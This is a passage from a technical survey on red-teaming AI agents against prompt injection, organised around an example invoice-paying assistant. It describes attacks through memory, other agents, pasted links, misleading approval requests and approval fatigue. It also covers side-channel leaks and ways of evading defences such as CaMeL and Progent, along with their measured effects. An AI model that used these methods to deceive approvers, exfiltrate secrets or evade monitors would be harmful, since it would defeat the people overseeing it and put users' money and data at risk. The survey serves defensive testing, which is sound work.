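*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that readily saving and retrieving notes in memory, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities. A system that barely uses its memory will therefore look secure, so a tester should measure both attack success and utility at several settings.

### Messages from other agents

An agent may trust a message from another agent because both work for the same company, but the other agent may have read something hostile. Fu and colleagues had a compromised coding agent write a new test file containing the attacker's instruction. A second agent, which shared no conversation with the first, ran the file, carried out the attack and wrote another file for a third. With each of three models, the instruction passed through five agents in this way. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often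 one would form by accident in a real project.

Agents can also confirm each other's mistakes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner. They then checked with the owner's Discord account, the account that might have been compromised.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, injection across agents succeeded in 16 of 120 runs (13.3%), but they say their single-turn tests cover work shared between agents poorly. A stronger test would let the attacker write everything that one agent sends. If the invoice assistant receives approved invoices from a purchasing agent, the tester would take over the purchasing agent completely and see what the assistant will pay. The tester should do this even if the purchasing agent resisted every attack in its own test,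 because the assistant's design may depend on an agent that can fail in ways that test missed.

### Text and links that the user pastes

When an accountant pastes a supplier's message into the chat, the defence treats it as if she had written it, though she may not have read it closely and could not have seen any hidden text. A tester should write the hostile text as a real email or web page, copy it as a user would, and paste it with an ordinary request, because typing it directly into the test could miss hidden text that copying would include. The tester should also send the same text in the body of an email that the assistant reads. If the assistant ignores it there but obeys it in the chat, the defence depends on users never pasting anything hostile.

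When a user's message includes a link, many assistants automatically fetch the page and add its title and description to the model's context, so the model reads text that the user didn't paste. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in these fields and asked an agent to summarise the page. The agent sent a secret to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs. The agent ran on a small open model with a minimal system prompt, and the secret was already in its context, so the rate probably overstates the danger to a well-configured product.

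In the same study, a check of the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the agent leaked the secret in a web request and then gave the user a normal summary. Splitting the secret across several requests also reduced the amount visible in any one request by 73%. These findings apply more widely, so the tester should record all of the agent's network traffic and examine the requests together.

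### Approval by the user

When the invoice assistant asks the user to approve a payment, the user's answer is also an input, and it can authorise almost anything. Kodathala and colleagues note that 15 of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed rely on some form of approval while the agent is running. An attacker doesn't need to forge the answer if he can influence what the user sees, change the action after it is approved, or make the user tired of reading the requests.

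#### What the approver sees

Kodathala and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that emails a report to the user's boss, as requested, but also sends a blind copy to the attacker. The agent's approval request describes everything except the blind copy. They showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers, since some companies already use models for this job. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, but refused when ordinary code displayed the actual recipients.

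Across 23 such attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when they saw the agent's description and 98% of the time when they saw the code's version. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the code's version, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of the refusals of harmless requests occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

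Accurate details don't help an approver who reads only the agent's explanation. In a replay of AgentDojo attacks, one simulated approver compared the displayed action with the task. It let through 54% of attacks when the agent described the action and 3% when code did. This approver knew exactly what the correct action looked like, so any person would let through more than 3%. A second simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote. It let through 54% with either description, because the screen with the code's description still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

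An agent can also obtain approval for one action and carry out another. Kodathala and colleagues examined common agent frameworks and could test eight approval mechanisms for this flaw. In four of them, another part of the program could change the action after the user had approved it. The tester should try this even if the approval screen is accurate, for example by changing the account number between the user's click and the payment.

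#### Wearing down attention

If a user wrongly approves each bad request with probability $p$, an attacker who can make $n$ independent requests succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=5\%$, the attacker has a 14% chance of success with three requests and 64% with twenty. $p$ is also likely to rise with each request as the user tires. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven approval mechanisms for a limit on the number of requests, and none had one. In five frameworks, a single turn of the model produced 20 requests at once.

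They also built a system that does limit approval requests. It shows one request at a time per session, allows six calls a minute and locks out the agent after three refusals. Flooding a simulated approver with requests succeeded every time without the limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. They assumed the approver's error rates, so the figures show that limits can help but don't estimate how many real users would give in.

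*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that real users had with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often approval works, since people rarely report the cases where it does.

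A company could test its own staff by mixing a few harmful requests into an ordinary day's work. It should vary how many ordinary requests come before each harmful one, because someone who catches a false account number in the first request may miss it in the fiftieth. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a design for comparing interfaces. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts but arranged them differently, which separates the effect of layout from that of information.

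Another option is to ask users for approval less often. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. Users can then pay more attention to the remaining requests, but nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, so the protection depends on the sandbox's settings. Letting users choose "always allow" also reduces requests, but permanently expands what the agent may do without asking.

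### What it costs to close a channel

Designers can secure some of these channels well enough that an attacker has to find another way in. They can sign data so that code can detect changes, pin a tool to a specific version, or limit what a source may authorise.

Signing works well for approvals. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, the user's phone signs the exact action, and a separate program carries out only what the phone signed. Attacks that changed the action after approval or reused an approval never succeeded against this design, whereas they always succeeded when the approval didn't name the action. The checks take a few milliseconds, but the company has to run the separate program on its own machine and users have to register their phones. Using the phone added no measurable protection over an accurate screen on the agent's machine, although the experiments didn't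 test an attacker who had taken over that machine.

Signing protects tool descriptions less well, because it proves who wrote the text but not that the text is harmless. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that even a properly registered tool can contain text that the model receives but the user's approval screen doesn't show.

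*Pinning* records a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user first approves it and rejects any later change. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this but didn't measure how much work it would create. It should need negligible computation, but somebody has to review each legitimate update, and users who see many harmless changes may start approving them without reading them. Pinning also keeps a description in place if it was hostile from the start, and it doesn't control what the tool's server returns later.

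Shaikh and Montaruli tried to catch hostile descriptions at the start with a scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, along with 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. An attacker who knew the scanner's rules could presumably avoid most of them. The framework Pydantic AI has a simpler rule that refuses any tool with the same name as an existing one. This rule blocked all 14 attacks that reused a name, regardless of their wording, but it also prevents two legitimate tools from sharing a name.

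*Limiting authority* can work even when nobody recognises the hostile text, but it is hard to write a rule that doesn't interfere with legitimate work. Fu and colleagues added a policy to the agent's prompt that prohibited broad classes of action, such as reading credentials or changing file permissions. To measure the policy's effect on legitimate work, they paired each attack with a legitimate request for a similar action.

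| Prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Explicit policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Explicit policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the explicit policy stopped most attacks but made GPT-5.4-mini nearly useless for these tasks. The attacks weren't adapted to the policy, so its protection may be weaker than these results suggest.

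The policy blocked every attempt, on both models, at the attack that made the agent repeat a repair 100 times. Both models still completed every legitimate repair, because no normal task requires a fixed number of pointless retries. For most of the other attacks, the harmful and legitimate actions were almost the same. For example, the agent's own team might routinely ask it to add a login key, but the same request from another team's server is an attack. Fu and colleagues suggest recording which team produced each message and using code to limit what that team can make the agent do, though they didn't build such a system.

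## Testing separation enforced outside the model

Several systems already use code to limit what a message can make an agent do, as Fu and colleagues suggest. The designers of these systems accept that an email may fool the model, so they restrict what the model can do afterwards. Testers then have to find the harmful actions that the restrictions still allow.

### Plans, labels and rules

In 2023 Willison proposed the *Dual-LLM* pattern, which divides an assistant between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to the reader, which has no tools. When the planner needs something from an email, program code gives the email to the reader, stores the answer under a name and passes the answer to the next tool, so the planner handles only the name.

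In CaMeL, a system from 2025, the planner writes a complete program before the assistant reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which earlier values each value depends on, and checks security policies before every tool call (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The planner can't adjust the program after seeing a result, so it has to know the format of every result in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to all their tool descriptions.

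For the invoice assistant, the planner might write this program:

```
for message in unread_mail():
    supplier = supplier_file.find(message.sender)
    if supplier:
        total = reader(message.body, "What is the total?")
        pay(supplier.account, total)
```

An email with an instruction to forward the mailbox fails here. The reader may follow the instruction, but it can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The forged second email from the supplier also fails, because the program goes through the records the mail service returned and takes each sender from the real field. New bank details in an email have no effect because the account number comes from the supplier file.

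That last protection depends on how the planner wrote the program. If the program had also taken the account number from the email, the assistant would pay the thief while following its plan exactly. A policy can prevent this by requiring every account number to come from the supplier file.

FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system, calls the planner again after each step but hides the tool results from it. Every value has one label for trust and one for secrecy. If $i$ is the trust level and $c$ the secrecy level, a value $z$ computed from $x$ and $y$ gets

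$$i(z)=\min(i(x),i(y)),\qquad c(z)=\max(c(x),c(y)).$$

The total in the program above is untrusted because it comes from an email, though a payment policy could still accept it.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, such as a rule listing the accounts that may receive money. It can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may update them during the task. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so it can check an account number only by its value.

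| Design | What program code guarantees | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM | The model that reads untrusted text cannot call tools | The answers it returns |
| CaMeL without policies | Every tool call belongs to a plan that the planner wrote without seeing untrusted data | The path through the plan and the arguments |
| CaMeL with policies | The same, and each call passes a check on where its arguments came from | Whatever the policy allows, and flows that the tracking misses |
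| FIDES | Labels follow the data, and calls that break the policy do not run | Whatever the policy allows, and flows that the designers chose not to track |
| Progent | Every call matches the rules in force at that moment | Permitted calls with false values, and the model that writes the rules |

Apart from Progent, these designs also depend on correct labels for the inputs.

Published figures for CaMeL come from different configurations. Narisetty and colleagues cite its designers' result that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Choi and colleagues measured a much larger loss in strict mode. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that turning on policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking suite. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies. Anyone who combines the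 best utility figure with the best security figure may be describing a system nobody has tested. A tester should measure both in the configuration the company will use.

### Branch steering

A fixed plan can contain choices that often depend on untrusted data. Suppose the user wants the assistant to pay invoices under \$500 directly and to get her approval for larger ones. The program might send the reader one question to check whether the total is below \$500 and, if the answer is "yes", a second to get the amount to pay. A dishonest supplier could write an invoice that makes the reader answer "yes" to the first question and "\$4,900" to the second. The assistant would then pay \$4,900 without her approval, even though the program ran exactly as written. The program would be safer if it requested the total once and compared that number with 500 in code.

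Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this attack *branch steering* and tested it on agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Such agents normally look at the screen before deciding on each action. CaMeL's planner must write the whole program without seeing the screen, so it needs a branch for everything that might appear. In the researchers' version, CaMeL-NOVA, the program observes the screen and checks a prediction (such as whether a cookie notice is showing) before acting. Plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

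The agent is only useful if its plans contain branches. Of 60 tasks, plans with an average of 11.3 branches completed 11 within three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 35. But anyone who controls part of the screen may be able to influence which branch the program takes.

Even with the extra branches, the agent solved far fewer tasks under isolation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts but only 31 on the first. Judging by the task counts, these 109 appear to be the tasks the same agent had solved without the defence. If so, the agent keeps about 28% of its original performance when given one attempt, not the 57% that Foerster and colleagues highlight.

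#### Redundant checks

A policy can name the accounts that may receive money, but it can't check a click at a given screen position, because the click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried two redundant checks on the reader's answers. One compared them with the web page's underlying code, and the other had a second model examine the screen.

They first attacked a routine step in which the program finds and dismisses cookie notices. An advertisement imitated such a notice, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The check against the page's code stopped this attack for static Google banners, because the code marked them as advertisements. It failed for HTML5 banners, where the attacker could replace that mark with one for a cookie notice. The second model struggled to catch fake notices without also blocking legitimate steps.

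The other attack used gradients to change the pixels of an advertisement. The reader then returned a plausible explanation and a screen position that seemed to fit the request, rather than a position on the advertisement itself, which would have looked suspicious. The attack got past the second model both when that model checked only the screenshot and when it also checked the page's code, even at a setting strict enough to block many harmless steps.

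These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often a real advertiser would succeed. The pixel attack requires gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of the reader or a similar enough model. Foerster and colleagues left for future work pixel attacks that target several readers at once. Still, one altered advertisement fooled both models, much as one traffic cone fooled both a camera and a lidar.

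The fixed plan limited the damage because the attacker could redirect existing steps but not add new ones. An attack on a generic step, such as dismissing a cookie notice, needs only one false answer, while diverting a bank transfer might require several that fit the details of a particular plan.

#### Replacing the reader

A tester doesn't need a successful pixel attack to find these weaknesses. He can replace the reader with a program that returns whatever answers would do the most harm, and see where the plan leads. If $v$ stands for the reader's answers, $P(v)$ for the tool calls that result and $H$ for the harm they do, he looks for

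$$\max_{v\in V}H(P(v)),$$

where $V$ contains every set of answers that the interpreter accepts. If the worst case is tolerable, nobody can do more damage to this plan by fooling the reader. Otherwise, the tester can search for emails or images that produce the harmful answers, to find out how difficult the attack is.

The tester should repeat this for many plans, because the planner writes a new one for each request. Foerster and colleagues sampled several plans for each task and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.393 on AgentDojo and 0.044 for CaMeL-NOVA. A safe plan is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe, even for the same request.

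### False values in permitted calls

The first invoice program has no branch that depends on the reader, but the reader still supplies the total. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, could ask for ten times the agreed price, and the program would pay that amount to the correct account.

Code can compare an invoice's total with the purchase order, provided the supplier can't edit the order. A simple limit on each payment is easier to add but allows more fraud. If the limit is \$1,000 and the code checks each call separately, a supplier can collect \$30,000 with 30 invoices. The tester should therefore try the largest permitted value and repeat permitted calls, as well as trying forbidden values.

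### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs its own copy of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrating agent called one agent to query a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider.

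The first two planners never received the instruction, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if it passed the text of an invoice to a separate payment agent as part of an order to pay.

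They also prove that the problem arises in any system where two or more agents call one another as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data. Some user request will lead one agent to include that data in an instruction to another. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's result and for a second call that uses it, which is true of most useful systems.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner sees the instruction but not the values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they move to another agent.

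Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked cases for each model and set-up. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all through boundary laundering. The benchmark therefore barely distinguishes the two versions of CaMeL, and the constructed attack and the proof are better evidence for multi-CaMeL than its benchmark result. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, which never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

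On another benchmark, giving each agent a separate CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Branch steering is still possible, because a tool's result can determine which of two prepared instructions an agent sends.

### Side channels

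A policy may stop a program from emailing a secret but overlook behaviour that reveals it indirectly. Garby and colleagues describe such a leak in CaMeL, based on an example that computer scientists have known for decades. In simplified form, the program is:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > limit:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(stranger)
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition leads the program to change it, but not when the condition leads the program to leave it unchanged.

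| Step | Balance above the limit | Balance at or below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `low` becomes false and secret | `low` stays true and public |
| Second condition | `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| Third condition | The program sends the email | The program sends nothing |

The value in the last condition is public in both cases, so the policy allows the email, and the stranger learns whether the balance exceeds the limit. An attacker who can't influence the planner would have to wait for it to write a program with this structure, so the leak is harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. But it disproves the claim that the labels catch every flow.

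A second leak comes from code outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed attempts, and no labels track what happens in that loop. If a secret determines whether the policy blocks an attempt, each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it, so twenty attempts could identify one value out of about a million.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) discuss leaks through repetition, errors and timing. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one. A tester can look for these leaks by running the same task twice with only the secret changed, then comparing everything an outsider could observe, including the number of requests,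 the errors and the time taken.

FIDES has a proof of security for its particular agent loop, but its designers relaxed the guarantee to keep the system useful. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES doesn't track secrets that influence a program only through the choices it makes. FIDES can also let values with few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", pass a policy, because its designers reasoned that such values can have little influence. They left this option off in their evaluation. A tester should check whether a deployment has it on, because a single "yes" may be enough to trigger a payment.

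Garby and colleagues propose an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. Their main theorem, put simply, is that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by preventing the program from finishing. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results. A program can make an exception only by using an explicit command that raises a value's trust, so a reviewer can find every exception in the code. A computer checked the proofs, and the software they describe also runs the agent.

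On AgentDojo's banking suite, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL run without policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. The suite has 144 cases, one ninth of that total, so the runs probably repeat the same cases. The two successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the theorem, which limits how information flows but doesn't establish that a policy forbids every harmful payment.

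### Text that misleads, and text that must decide

These designs control actions, so an attacker may still mislead the user through the assistant's report. Suppose a supplier's email gives a false telephone number for payment queries, and the assistant includes it in a summary. No tool call breaks a policy, but the user may call the number and give a thief her bank details. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms. A tester who examines only tool calls will miss these harms, so someone also has to read what the assistant tells the user.

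In other tasks, the choice of action depends on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner can prepare for this with one branch and let the reader supply the date. It can't prepare for a request to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, because those instructions might be anything.

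The designer then has three unattractive options. The assistant can refuse the task, the planner can read the email and lose its protection, or the user can approve each action, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence, because nobody has a principled account of which ones a system can do safely.

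AgentDojo contains few tasks that depend on the content of a message, which may make defences enforced outside the model look more practical than they are. According to Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDyn re-evaluated CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT on open-ended tasks and found problems with assigning policies and with legitimate work being blocked. A tester should therefore include requests that depend on the content of a message.

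### Models inside the defence

Some defences use program code for the final decision but rely on a language model to prepare it. An attacker can then target that model instead of the code.

#### Progent's policy writer

The policy writer, the model that updates Progent's rules, can widen them after reading tool results. Narisetty and colleagues exploited this with an injection that described the attacker's action as harmless, already approved and necessary. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran a standard AgentDojo attack with and without Progent, then the new attack with Progent. The table gives averages over three runs, with utility measured under attack.

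| Suite | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and new attack | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent | Utility, Progent and new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

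Progent reduced average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Progent also cut utility by about 40% and required around 15 times as many model calls per task. The workspace suite provides no evidence about security, because the attacks failed there even without a defence.

The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain the drop on Slack, but they didn't check this by trying the attack on the undefended agent. Recording how often the policy writer permitted the attacker's action would also help.

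In banking, attack success roughly doubled, from about four successes in 216 runs to about eight. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the change as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either result. The three repetitions used the same cases at the model's least random setting, so their close agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't show that other tasks would give similar results.

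Narisetty and colleagues wrote their one attack by hand and ran no search for better ones. Their paper is not peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the approach they tested. But their result agrees with adaptive tests by Progent's own designers, who reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o.

They acknowledge that an attack using only permitted actions might still work. Many data injections are such attacks, and Choi and colleagues' data injections succeeded against Progent far more than 2.6% of the time.

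#### SafeFlow's labels

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives models a larger role in defending systems where several agents divide up a task. A model labels the request with risks, such as access to a password or sending data outside the company. Code copies the labels from step to step, and a model reconstructs the context of each step from messages and tool results. Fixed rules then allow or block irreversible actions. The models can't remove a label, but if they fail to add one, the rules can't act on that risk.

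Across four benchmarks, which include harmful requests from users as well as injections, SafeFlow reduced attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. Dai and colleagues then tried three ways of hiding the evidence from the defence, which raised attack success to between 20.9% and 24.5%. Disguising a tool or its target worked best. Wrapping the requests in known jailbreaks raised attack success to as much as 32.3%.

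These attacks also worked better without the defence, so their greater strength explains part of the increase. But SafeFlow reduced their success rate by a smaller proportion. With SafeFlow, the success rate was 18% of the undefended rate in the original test, 26% for the attacks that hid evidence and 38% for the strongest jailbreak.

Injections aimed at the model that reconstructs the context had less effect. Attack success ranged from 14.1% to 15.4%, and false claims of authorisation worked best. But Dai and colleagues used three fixed kinds of injection, didn't search for better ones, and didn't report combining them with a disguised tool, which may be the attacker's best approach.

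### Assuming the model already obeys the attacker

A tester can assume that an attacker always fools the model, which avoids having to guess how easily he can do it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* uses this assumption to compare four kinds of program check on 13 tasks. The simplest allows only certain tools. Two others also examine the tools' arguments, one with simple code and the other with hardened code. The strictest permits only what the current task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

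The table shows how many of 33 variations on an attack each check would let through, and how often attacks succeeded in three tests. In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B faced fixed attacks. The other two tests simulated the model but ran the real checking code. In one of these, the simulated attacker had 25 attempts and varied the arguments, and in the other it controlled the model completely.

| Check | Variations allowed | Real model, fixed attacks | Simulated adaptive attacker | Simulated compromised model |
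|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools only | 27 of 33 | 67% | 85% | 92% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 of 33 | 21% | 85% | 92% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 of 33 | 22% | 31% | 62% |
| Limits tied to the task | 1 of 33 | 8% | 8% | 23% |

The simple and hardened checks looked equally good against fixed attacks. They differed only when the attacker varied the arguments, for example by adding a second recipient to a permitted one or using a web address with the same ending as a trusted one. Testers should therefore attack the checking code directly with unusual arguments, without waiting for a model to propose them.

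The simulation of a compromised model requires few assumptions about language models, because the simulated model tries every attack in a fixed library. Its results depend mainly on the checking code and how complete the library is. The paper's results on human approval are less reliable because they depend on assumed error rates for the reviewers.

With the strictest check, the attacks that still succeeded did less serious harm. In the real-model tests, they all made the agent write a false version of a report on pressure readings that it was allowed to write. In the simulation, a compromised model succeeded on 3 of 13 tasks but never took a severe action, such as changing a machine's settings. More argument checks wouldn't stop a false report, because the tool, the file and the format are all permitted.

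### A proof for actions and a measurement for text

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) presents a proof about actions and measures a defence for text. Each input channel has a fixed rank, from the operator's instructions down to web pages. Program code takes the task from the highest-ranked channel and authorises an action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs, found no violations, and proved that longer chains of inputs can't raise a source's rank.

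This doesn't stop a web page from influencing the wording of an answer. To reduce that influence, a model first rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain factual statements. The program then puts the result in a block marked with the text's rank and a random string. On new test cases, this raised the share of resisted injections from 27% to 94%. The model completed 22 of 30 ordinary tasks correctly, down from 23.

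Shkolnikov also had a larger model search for attacks against the finished defence. The defence resisted attack in 87% of 30 scenarios, whether the attacker had a replica of it or saw only its outputs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%, so the test is too imprecise to show whether adaptation made the attacks more effective. Successful attacks typically changed the language or form of the answer, for example by turning a summary into a haiku. All 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action failed, as expected from the proof.

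The proof assumes that the program assigns the ranks correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code. It also assumes that lower-ranked content can supply material for an action but not control it. For the invoice assistant, this would rule out a payment ordered by a stranger's email. If the user orders the payment and the supplier's email supplies the amount, the action would apparently still have the user's authority, so the proof wouldn't rule out paying an inflated invoice.

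## Measuring the result and stating what it shows

After running a thousand attacks on the invoice assistant, the tester has a record of the emails, model output and tool calls from each one. He still has to decide which attacks succeeded, and what he can infer from the number of successes about attacks he hasn't tried.

### Counting completed actions

A run should count as a success for the attacker when the action he wanted is complete, for example when money has gone to the wrong account or a secret has reached a server the tester controls. A check in code may still block a payment that the model proposes, so Alpay and Alpay treat proposed and executed actions separately. If the model proposes a forbidden action in a share $p$ of attacked runs, and the check misses a share $r$ of those proposals, the attack succeeds in a share $rp$ of those runs.

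With $p=20\%$ and $r=5\%$, 1% of attacks succeed. The tester should report all three numbers, since $p$ measures how much the design depends on the check. He should also measure $r$ on proposals an attacker has shaped. An attacker who knows the check will look for proposals it misses, so $r$ may be much higher for attacks than for ordinary mistakes.

### How scoring goes wrong

The easiest way to score a run is to search the output for a string. Alpay and Alpay plant a marker in the hostile text, such as a made-up secret or the name of a forbidden action, and count a violation whenever the marker appears in the response. This method can count a false violation when the assistant quotes the forbidden action to warn the user about an email, and it can miss a real one when the assistant reveals a secret in different words. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge the second problem, and say that a violation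 proves the system insecure while a lack of violations doesn't certify it as secure.

They also run each case with harmless text in place of the attack and subtract how often the marker appears in those runs. This corrects for accidental matches but not for outputs that merely quote the attack, because the harmless text contains no marker to quote.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid the quotation problem in their SecFid benchmark by planting questions whose answers aren't in the text. One question asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that copies or translates the question doesn't produce the word "California", so the word is good evidence that the model answered the question.

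Some testers use a language model as the judge instead, although an attack can fool it too, as Nasr and colleagues warn. A judge's errors matter more when successes are rare. If it recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the reported rate is

$$sp+f(1-p),$$

where $p$ is now the true success rate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It reports about 15 successes, three times the true number. The tester can correct this by reading 15 records. If the judge had missed some successes instead, he would have to search the other 985 records to find them.

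It is therefore better for a judge to count some failed attacks as successes than to miss successful ones. The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5 describes a judge of this kind for attacks on the company's browser agent. The judge sometimes flagged failed attacks but missed almost no successful ones, so the reported success rates are probably slightly too high.

A correct score can still be misleading if the agent lacks the skill to do what the attacker wants. Narisetty and colleagues investigated why no attack succeeded against their small agent in AgentDojo's workspace suite, even without a defence. When they asked it directly to carry out the attacker's six goals, it managed only three. Half of their 48 cases therefore had little chance of producing a success, whether or not the agent obeyed the email. Inability wasn't the whole explanation, because in one run they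 describe, the agent read the injection and answered the user's question about appointments instead. A tester should first give the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request, and report separately on the goals it can achieve.

### Success over repeated attempts

Some developers now report how attack success grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts. The last column of the table shows what these figures would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

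| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The success rate over the first ten attempts was equivalent to a constant 4.0% chance per attempt, but over the next ninety it was equivalent to only 0.65%. This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so the later attempts are made on the hard ones. For example, suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the reported rates.

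Three numbers are too few to show that this statistical model is right. Successive attempts may also have used similar tricks, so an AI model that resisted one tended to resist the others. In either case, the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The invoice assistant might be one of the easy scenarios, where at least one of a hundred emails would almost certainly succeed, or one where no attack in the benchmark works. A tester should therefore publish the result for each scenario as well as the average.

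#### Where the figures come from

Anthropic's system card reports results at one, ten and a hundred attempts only for Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan selected the attacks from a public contest, keeping those that worked on several models. The attacks are strong, but nobody adapted them to Opus 4.5. A VentureBeat comparison of developers' tests and a paper by Narisetty and colleagues both present these three figures as the results of a different test, an adaptive attack on coding agents.

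The system card contains two sets of ART results, one for indirect prompt injection alone and one that also includes direct attacks by the user. The Decoder doesn't specify which set it used. Neither does ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, though it attributes the 4.7% and 63% to the version of the model that reasons at length before answering, which Anthropic calls extended thinking.

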